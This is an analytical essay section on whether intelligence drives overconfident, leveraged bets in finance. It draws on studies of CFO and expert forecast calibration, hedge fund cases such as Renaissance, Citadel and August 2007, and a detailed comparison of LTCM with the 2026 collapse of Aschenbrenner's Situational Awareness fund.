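Chief financial officers are closer to LTCM's partners, because they are successful professionals whose job is to judge financial risk. Each quarter, Duke University researchers asked them to predict the S&P 500's return over the next year and to give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing it. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analyzed more than 13,300 of these forecasts, made over ten years. The actual return fell within the range 36 percent of the time.

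In a longer run of 14,800 forecasts reported by Benefits Canada, the average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent. But the forecast ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, while actual yearly returns had one of 17.1. Assuming a bell curve, a finance chief with these beliefs would give a range from −2 to 12 percent, while a well-calibrated one would give −17 to 27 percent. The finance chiefs were overprecise, but they hardly overestimated returns.

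LTCM's misjudgment was not much bigger than the finance chiefs', whose standard deviation was too small by a factor of about 3.1. If the partners' monthly figure was too small by the same factor, the loss of August 1998 shrinks from 8.3 standard deviations to 2.7, and on a bell curve a month that bad comes about once in 22 years instead of once in 1,600 trillion. An error that is ordinary among finance chiefs would be enough to produce the absurd number, without any special arrogance in Nobel laureates. The cases differ in that the partners' estimate had for four years been higher than the volatility they saw, whereas the finance chiefs' ranges were too narrow in most years, and they could have noticed.

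*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual executives over time and found that they widened their forecast ranges by about 7.5 percentage points after a miss, but would have needed another 23.1 to be well calibrated. Even the executives with the longest record in the survey fell short of that. Campbell Harvey, one of the researchers, said in Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* that "they don't learn enough." Boutros and colleagues favor the explanation that people who start out very sure of a belief will treat a surprise as weak evidence against it, as Bayes's rule implies they should.

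Three other findings resemble the LTCM story. Executives lowered the bottom of their forecast ranges in turbulent times, but the ranges were still least accurate then. Executives who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own firms' projects. Their firms also invested and borrowed more, in both the 2010 working paper and the published version. The borrowing result is the best field evidence linking overprecision to debt, but it is a correlation, and firms that favor debt may also favor confident finance chiefs.

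None of the executives took an intelligence test, and the survey had no comparison group of less able people doing the same job. It shows that people with successful careers in finance can still be overprecise, but it can't show that ability causes overprecision.

### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or giving advice on politics and economics. Most of them had postgraduate degrees. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did about as well as someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists hardly beat well-read people from other fields. About 15 percent of the events they had called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of the events they had called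 certain did not.

The style of thinking of Tetlock's experts mattered more than their credentials. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels of "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better and were better calibrated. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with strong views making long-term predictions in their own specialty. This is the closest field data come to Buffett's blind spot, but it applied only to some experts, and Tetlock did not compare people by intelligence.

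LTCM's partners are hard to classify as foxes or hedgehogs. They argued over single trades for weeks and cared about the tax rules of Italian bonds, as foxes would, but they were making the same big bet in almost every market.

From 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which teams of volunteers put probabilities on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of its forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. People who did better on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test, made smaller errors (a correlation of about −0.23), as did people who were more open-minded or knew more about politics. Accuracy was about twice as strongly correlated with how often people revised their forecasts as with their Raven's scores, though this is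 partly because people who revise late have seen more news.

Training and teamwork also improved accuracy. Later work on the tournament found that a probability lesson of about an hour cut errors by roughly 6 to 11 percent, and the benefit lasted for the year. Don Moore and colleagues (2017) found that forecasters were well calibrated over three years, with average confidence about 3 points above accuracy. Most of the excess was in the most confident forecasts, and training reduced it. Unlike finance chiefs, the forecasters knew they would be scored on every question.

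### How good forecasters can be too sure

The tournament used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters face the same 100 events, half of which happen.

| Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for all 100 | 50 happened | 0.25 |
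| 90% for 50 events, 10% for the others | 45 of the 50 happened, and 5 of the others | 0.09 |
| 95% for the same 50, 5% for the others | The same | 0.0925 |

The forecaster who gives probabilities of 95 and 5 percent is far more accurate than the one who says 50 percent for everything, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. But she is overprecise, since the events she gives 5 percent happen 10 percent of the time, while the cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing which events are likely.

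Her overprecision barely affects her ranking, since her score is 0.0925 instead of 0.09. It would matter much more in a business where one of those unlikely events is fatal. If she ran a fund that faced such a risk once a year, she would expect it to last 20 years on average, but it would last 10. A forecaster can therefore have a good record and still make the error that ruins a heavily indebted fund.

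Rare events have also surprised good forecasters since LTCM's collapse. In 2022 a tournament on long-term risks brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people who had come near the top of earlier contests. Four of its questions concerned progress in artificial intelligence by 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred about a 10 percent chance, and the specialists gave them about 25 percent. The four misses had one cause, the whole field moving faster than expected, so they count against the forecasters less than four independent misses would. LTCM's trades went wrong together in a similar way.

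### From able amateurs to a team of elite traders

High scorers in these studies are bright, but not by Munger's standard. In the Finnish data, the top score band begins at an IQ of 126 and averages about 132 if scores follow a bell curve. About five of the 158,044 men in the participation study would be expected to reach 160, and they are in the same group as thousands who scored 130. The volunteers in Tetlock's tournament did better on tests than about 70 percent of the public, and the superforecasters did better than about 80 percent, which corresponds to an IQ of around 113.

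*Are Smarter People Better Investors?*, a post on the blog Of Dollars and Data, points out that the Finnish results fit Buffett's advice that an investor with an IQ of 160 should give away 30 points, since the work doesn't need them. On that view, the benefit of intelligence levels off somewhere near the top of the Finnish scale. The Finnish data can't confirm this, or rule out that judgment gets worse above an IQ of 150.

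People who invest are also not representative of the public. Handley reports that 10 percent of the lowest scorers took part in the stock market, compared with 47 percent of the highest. Income, wealth and other differences explain part of the gap, but about 20 percentage points remain, and the gap is nearly as wide among the richest tenth. Low scorers who buy shares are therefore less typical of their group than high scorers who do. They may be unusually confident, in which case the comparison exaggerates the faults of low scorers in general.

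Famous fund managers are subject to a stronger kind of selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious funds earn 10 percent a year, while bold funds earn 40 percent by borrowing more but go bust in a disaster that comes about once in 12 years. There is a 71 percent chance of no disaster in the first four years. If none occurs, each bold fund grows to 3.8 times its original size, and each cautious fund to only about 1.5 times. The top of the performance table then contains only bold managers, whether or not they are cleverer than the rest. Tetlock similarly found that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. By 1997 LTCM had gone four years without a disaster, and its partners were the most celebrated people in their business.

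Professional fund managers would make a better comparison with LTCM than Finnish conscripts do, but the measures of their intelligence are poor. Grinblatt and colleagues cite two studies in which mutual funds did better when their managers had attended colleges or business schools with higher average test scores. A school's average is a weak measure of one graduate's ability, and a good school also provides useful contacts. These funds also borrow little or nothing, so even a very overconfident manager can have a bad year and keep his fund.

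## Other funds run by able people, including Situational Awareness in 2026

Hedge funds that borrow heavily are more comparable to LTCM than mutual funds are, but people usually cite such hedge funds after they have failed.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Selection on outcome means choosing cases by how they ended, then looking for the cause in something they share. Someone who reads only about fatal car crashes will notice that most of the drivers had passed a driving test, and might conclude that the test is dangerous. A list of brilliant people who lost fortunes has the same flaw. Testing claim 4, that intelligence made the partners' errors more likely or worse, requires all four boxes of a table like this.

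| | Ruined, or nearly | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation for exceptional ability | LTCM, Situational Awareness | Renaissance Technologies, Citadel |
| No such reputation | Amaranth, Archegos | Thousands of funds that nobody writes about |

Claim 4 is about the share of each row that falls in the left column, among funds that borrow similar amounts. Books and newspapers cover the top left box thoroughly. The top right is only partly known because the most successful firms are secretive, and in the bottom left we know only of the failures big enough to make news. Hardly anybody has counted the bottom right, so nobody can calculate the two shares.

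The rows are unreliable too. Few managers have published test scores, so observers infer ability from careers, and good returns make a manager look cleverer. A fund can therefore enter the top row because it has done well, and leave it when it stops doing well.

### Filling in the boxes

James Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies and staffed it mostly with mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts the average annual return of its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018 at 66 percent before fees and 39 percent after. Medallion also borrowed heavily. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2014 that Renaissance had used option contracts with two banks to trade with up to about 20 times its own money. Medallion's long survival is evidence against the view that brilliance and debt together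 usually lead to ruin.

Medallion makes a very large number of small, short-lived trades, and Renaissance limits the fund's size by paying out profits. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, later one of the firm's chief executives, as saying that the firm was right 50.75 percent of the time. Ten thousand independent $1 bets at those odds, each paying even money, win $150 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. A single $10,000 bet at the same odds has the same average gain, but a standard deviation of about $10,000.

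Renaissance's highly intelligent staff did not protect its outside investors from losses in 2020. Its Medallion fund gained about 76 percent that year, while the funds open to them lost between a fifth and a third, even though the same firm ran both with the same kind of recruits.

Citadel, the hedge fund firm that Ken Griffin founded in 1990, nearly failed in 2008, when its two largest funds lost about half their value. Brown thinks it survived largely because its investors could not withdraw their money. If they had been able to, people might now cite Citadel alongside LTCM.

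Meriwether's second fund, JWM Partners, came closest to repeating LTCM, with several of the same partners and similar trades but less debt. Its main fund lost 44 percent between September 2007 and February 2009, and he closed it that July. Scholes had helped to found another firm, Platinum Grove, whose largest fund was down 38 percent for 2008 by mid-October, when it stopped withdrawals. The average hedge fund lost about 19 percent that year. LTCM's alumni therefore did worse than most in the next major flight to liquidity, though JWM's loss was much smaller than LTCM's, which was more than 90 percent. They seem to have learned to borrow less, but not to avoid trades that lose money when everyone wants cash.

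Amaranth lost $6.4 billion on natural gas in 2006, according to Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen, reporting for Reuters. Archegos, the private firm of the investor Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021 after borrowing heavily to buy a handful of stocks. The men who placed these bets were experienced professionals, but hardly anyone treats the losses as a lesson about IQ. Archegos is also a poor comparison to LTCM because a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and some of his borrowing depended on what he had told his banks.

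### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many funds that picked shares by computer lost money at the same time, with no apparent explanation in the news about those shares. The funds' staff had much the same training as the people at Renaissance. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tried to reconstruct the week without access to any fund's holdings. They simulated a simple strategy from the academic literature, which each day buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better.

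The last column below is for a fund that bought $4 of shares and sold $4 short for every dollar of capital, a ratio Khandani and Lo thought plausible.

| Date | Return with $1 bought and $1 sold short | Return with $4 of each |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that sold everything on Thursday night had lost 25 percent in three days, while one that held on until Friday evening had lost about 7 percent. Khandani and Lo inferred that a large fund or trading desk had quickly sold similar positions, probably to raise cash for losses in some unrelated market, and that its selling pushed others to cut theirs. Hurried selling explains the quick rebound better than bad news about the companies does. The inference is indirect, and they presented it as a hypothesis.

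They also found that the strategy's average profit fell from 1.38 percent a day in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, before trading costs. A fund that wanted its old returns had to borrow more for each dollar of capital. LTCM's partners had the same problem when other firms copied their trades.

Medallion lost roughly a fifth of its value that week, by Zuckerman's account. Simons ordered cuts to its positions, though some colleagues wanted to trust the model, and the fund still finished the year up more than 70 percent after fees. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row, nine years after LTCM's collapse had discredited such figures. August 2007 gives claim 4 some unusual support, because highly trained people who have read the same research tend to hold the same positions. They can therefore all lose money in the same week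 even if each of them judges his own trades well.

### A fund built on an essay

People now compare LTCM most often with Situational Awareness, a San Francisco hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. Economist Writing Every Day's *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness* quotes an economics professor who ranked his record above any other student's in the department in 20 years. Although this is not a test score, it is better direct evidence of ability than anyone has published for LTCM's partners.

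In 2023 he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in 2024, alleging that he had leaked information, which he disputes. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay predicting that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. He then started a fund of the same name. He had never invested professionally, whereas most of Meriwether's group had spent years trading bonds at Salomon.

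The fund bought companies that supply the AI industry, such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and the data-centre operator CoreWeave. It shorted software firms that AI might displace, and it took stakes in private companies, above all the AI developer Anthropic. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the fund had $1.5 billion in October 2025. By June 2026 its filings were "studied like scripture", a Wall Street Journal phrase quoted in *Risk Management* (Grossman, 2026).

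On July 24, with AI stocks already falling, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had gained 439 percent after fees in the first half of the year. He presented the fall as a chance to buy, and AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) quotes him recommending it as "a particularly good time to add funds". Meriwether had also asked for new money in the middle of a collapse. Both men needed the cash, so their letters are weak evidence of what they privately expected.

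### The last week of July

*He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, gives the fullest account. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had financed the fund's rise, and some firms had offered to lend it four to five times its capital. As its holdings reached record prices, it looked for more lenders, but Barclays turned it down because so much of its money was in one sector.

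Many of the fund's stocks then fell 30 percent or more, while some of the software companies it had bet against rose 20 percent. The banks demanded more collateral, so Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise it, which lowered the value of his remaining holdings. Other traders could guess who was selling. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), citing other outlets' reporting, says that he also tried to raise cash from the private holdings, but that a sale of $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares fell through.

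Citadel called on Wednesday, July 29. Griffin and his senior staff reviewed the positions overnight and, before the market opened on Thursday, bought most of the listed portfolio at more than 10 percent below its market value. Aschenbrenner repaid his lenders and kept the private stakes. The fund had lost about 67 percent that month.

### Which figures agree

The reported returns are consistent. A gain of 439 percent turns $1 into $5.39, and a 67 percent loss then leaves $1.78, close to the gain of "around 80%" that the fund reported for the year. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund lost 65 percent after fees over the whole third quarter and was up 88.5 percent for the year to September. It must therefore have gained about 6 percent in August and September.

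The reports of the fund's size are inconsistent. Bloomberg gives a fall from $45 billion to about $10 billion, which is 78 percent, but a 67 percent loss that ended at $10 billion would have started from about $30 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of more than $20 billion for the earlier total. Perhaps the $45 billion includes borrowed money, or some investors' money was held outside the main fund. The loss was between $13 billion and the $35 billion in the headline of The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* (2026). LTCM lost $4.6 billion, or roughly $9 billion in today's money.

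Reports of the fund's debt are also imprecise. Roytburg gives leverage of three to four times, then describes it as $3 to $4 borrowed for each dollar of capital, which would make positions four to five times capital. Neither figure can have applied to the whole fund all month. With $4 of AI stocks for each dollar of capital, a 30 percent fall would lose 120 percent of the capital. Part of the capital was in private companies that banks wouldn't lend against, and the fund was selling as prices fell.

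Investors' results depended on when they invested. The fund gained about 1,000 percent in its first two years, through May 2026, and about another 46 percent in June. A dollar invested at the start was worth about $16 at the end of June and $5.60 at the end of September, while a dollar invested on July 1 was worth 35 cents by the end of September. Much of the money had come in recently. Payne (2026), in *Payne's Perspective*, puts the fund at $2 billion in January, and returns alone would have raised that to only about $11 billion by July. At LTCM, even a dollar invested on the first day and left in until the end shrank to about 25 cents.

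### From August to December

Within weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed large banks for information about the fund's trading, as Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) reported on August 24 in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*. They noted that such inquiries can end without any action. The fund replied that regulators would naturally look at a high-profile firm with large gains or losses, and promised to cooperate.

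Aschenbrenner made a new $400 million bet on August 6, a week after the sale, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. The fund returned to listed shares in September. At the end of that month it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI fell 58 percent in October and another 11 percent in November. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still owned the shares. If it did, it lost about $275 million on them, which is less than 3 percent of a $10 billion fund. A loss of that size would not force a fund without debt to sell.

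By mid-November he was talking to banks and investors about borrowing again. The banks included Jefferies, which had earlier refused the fund because it was uneasy about the fund's hedging. He had about 30 employees, up from eight in a June filing, and was looking for a chief risk officer. Brown had complained in August that nobody at the firm had the job of deciding how much leverage was too much.

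Anthropic's stock-market listing also changes the risk. Brown pointed out that the fund had kept its Anthropic stake through July because no bank would lend against private shares, so no bank could force their sale. After the listing, about 70 percent of the fund's portfolio was in listed shares. Once the fund is free to sell its Anthropic stock or borrow against it, that protection will be gone.

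### Whom people blamed

Aschenbrenner accepted full responsibility in his letter of July 30 and promised to hold his listed shares without debt for now. Sen and Saini, who saw the letter for Reuters, quote him as writing that the fund "came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us". He also compared the episode to a bank run and blamed part of the fall on short sellers who had targeted his holdings.

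The Journal reported that rival traders worked out what he owned and bet against it. But the short-selling data firm S3 found that the fund was not the target of predatory shorts, according to PULSE's *Situational Awareness Not Target of Predatory Shorts, S3 Says* (2026). Both could be partly right, because traders who expect a forced sale can sell shares they already own, which does not show up as short selling. Either way, the excuse resembles the partners' account of September 1998. It probably describes the final days correctly, but a fund without debt could have ignored the short sellers.

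In *A Story as Old as Time*, Craig Pirrong, a finance professor who blogs as cpirrong (2026), describes an investor who has a winning streak, comes to believe the talk of his genius, and borrows more. When prices turn, he has to sell, and his positions are so large that his own sales move the market. Pirrong tells LTCM's story the same way. He also blames the banks that lent so much against one theme. He rejects the theory, popular among Aschenbrenner's admirers, that Citadel engineered the collapse of Aschenbrenner's fund by predicting a rise in interest rates, and argues that the fund was already failing by then.

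His comparison with Archegos explains why the end was so orderly. Hwang's lenders agreed to sell his holdings slowly, but each bank did better if it sold before the others. Morgan Stanley sold $5 billion, the others rushed to sell too, and several took large losses. A single buyer of the whole portfolio doesn't have to compete with other banks to sell first.

An older anecdote supports Pirrong's complaint about banks. In Practical Stock Investing's *Archegos vs. Long Term Capital Management (LTCM)* (2021), a former fund manager recalls that when he thought of starting a hedge fund, he learned that his bank's help in raising money would depend entirely on how much he was willing to borrow. But some lenders, including Barclays and Jefferies, did refuse, as a few had refused LTCM.

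Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, comes closest to defending claim 4. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) reports his argument that the industry treats conviction as a virtue, although it leads managers to put too much into one idea and to borrow for it. That exposes them to truncation risk, the danger that a bad month ends the bet before it can pay off. He thinks intelligence makes this worse because it strengthens conviction, and he cites LTCM as a precedent.

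The argument that conviction leads to larger positions is convincing, and the survey of finance chiefs found something similar. The argument that intelligence leads to conviction is weaker. In the experiments, people who reasoned better were slightly less overconfident, though experts were at least as sure as nonexperts when they were wrong. Aschenbrenner also had a more ordinary reason for conviction, having been right for two years.

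### How far the two cases match

| | LTCM | Situational Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Many price gaps would narrow | AI suppliers would rise and software firms would fall |
| Basis | Models, past prices, knowledge of institutions | One man's forecast about a technology |
| Positions for each $1 of capital | About $28 | About $3 to $5 |
| Worst month | About −80%, in September 1998 | About −67%, in July 2026 |
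| Who took over | Fourteen firms, which the New York Fed called together | Citadel, in a private sale |
| What was left | About a tenth of the fund, for the old owners | About $10 billion, mostly in private companies |

LTCM appears to have had about seven times as much leverage as Aschenbrenner's fund, but it lost only 3.6 percent of the assets it had held in January, while his stocks fell by about 30 percent. Multiplying leverage by the fall gives a loss of roughly 100 percent of capital for LTCM and 90 to 150 percent for a portfolio like his. A fund with much less debt can therefore lose as large a share of its capital if its assets are more volatile.

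LTCM's partners had better grounds for their mistake, because four years of results had been less volatile than they had estimated. The newer fund's risk could be seen without a model of rare events. Brown generously assumes that an AI portfolio beats cash by 40 percent a year, with volatility of 50 percent. Under those assumptions, the Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth, gives leverage of 1.6. The table extends his assumptions to leverage of 4.

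| | Leverage 1.6 | Leverage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical half-year | +17% | −18% |
| Chance of gaining 439% or more in half a year | 1 in 280 | 1 in 11 |
| A month with a loss of 67% or more | Practically never | About once in 32 months |

Someone who borrows far too much is therefore about 25 times as likely to have the half-year that made Aschenbrenner famous as someone who borrows the right amount, so Brown reads the 439 percent as a warning. At leverage of 4, a fund has slightly less than an even chance of getting through its first two years without a month like July. The fund manager Cliff Asness joked to The Free Press that one should never go "full Kelly", but on these numbers the fund's leverage was two and a half times the full Kelly level. Leverage of 4 would be right only if the stocks beat cash by 100 percent a year.

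He was aware of the danger in general. Payne quotes him as saying in a 2024 interview that "not blowing up" was his first and second task. But the size of the bet did not reflect that awareness, as was also the case with Merton's warning to his students.

The funds ended differently mostly because they owned different things. One firm could value a portfolio of listed shares overnight, but LTCM's contracts tied it to dozens of trading partners, and Buffett's offer for the whole fund had lapsed. Without the New York Fed's invitation to meet, LTCM's creditors might have raced each other to sell, as Hwang's did.

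Both portfolios rose in value after their owners lost control of them. Grossman infers from the later rise in AI shares that the fund might have survived if it had held on a little longer. But relief at Citadel's purchase caused some of that rise, just as relief at the rescue did in 1998. In October several AI stocks then fell by a third or more, so an owner who had kept the debt might only have postponed the sale. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* separates the forecast from the bet, which seems right whatever the shares do next.

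### Intelligence, leverage or a run of success

Grossman finds that the two funds share a fast start, borrowing and extraordinarily impressive people. Each also occurs in funds that survived.

Intelligence is the worst-fitting explanation. Medallion had plenty of it and borrowed heavily, yet did not collapse. The 2026 case in the bottom row of the table can also be compared with thousands of people in South Korea who made nearly the same bet as Aschenbrenner in the same months. Brown reports that Korean investors' borrowing to buy shares reached a record 38 trillion won, or $26.4 billion, in June, much of it to buy the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The Korean market then lost about a third, and many of those investors faced their lenders' demands in the same week as he did. Nobody has compared the share of them who went under with the share of clever professionals who did, so claim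 4 isn't refuted, but the Korean investors show that little of the story depends on exceptional intelligence.

Leverage is a much better explanation, since neither fund would have had to sell without it. Debt does not explain everything, though. Brown believes Citadel carries more gross exposure than Situational Awareness ever did, but Citadel spreads it over thousands of positions and quickly cuts the traders who lose. The ruinous combination is debt that lenders can call in at short notice and positions that all lose money for the same reason. Aschenbrenner's purchases and short sales looked as if they would offset each other, but both needed investors to stay excited about AI. LTCM's partners had a harder time seeing that their trades were one bet.

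A run of success explains how LTCM and Situational Awareness could become so exposed. It persuaded banks to lend, attracted imitators who later sold the same assets, and probably made the managers surer of their estimates. It also brought Aschenbrenner most of his investors just before the fall. Pirrong's account of the winning streak fits him better than it fits LTCM, whose leverage at the end of 1997 was about what it had been two years earlier. But Medallion has had the longest run of success. Its record comes from an enormous number of separate small trades, so three good decades are good evidence of whether its method works. LTCM's four good years and Situational Awareness's two are weaker evidence, because each run was closer to the result of a single bet.
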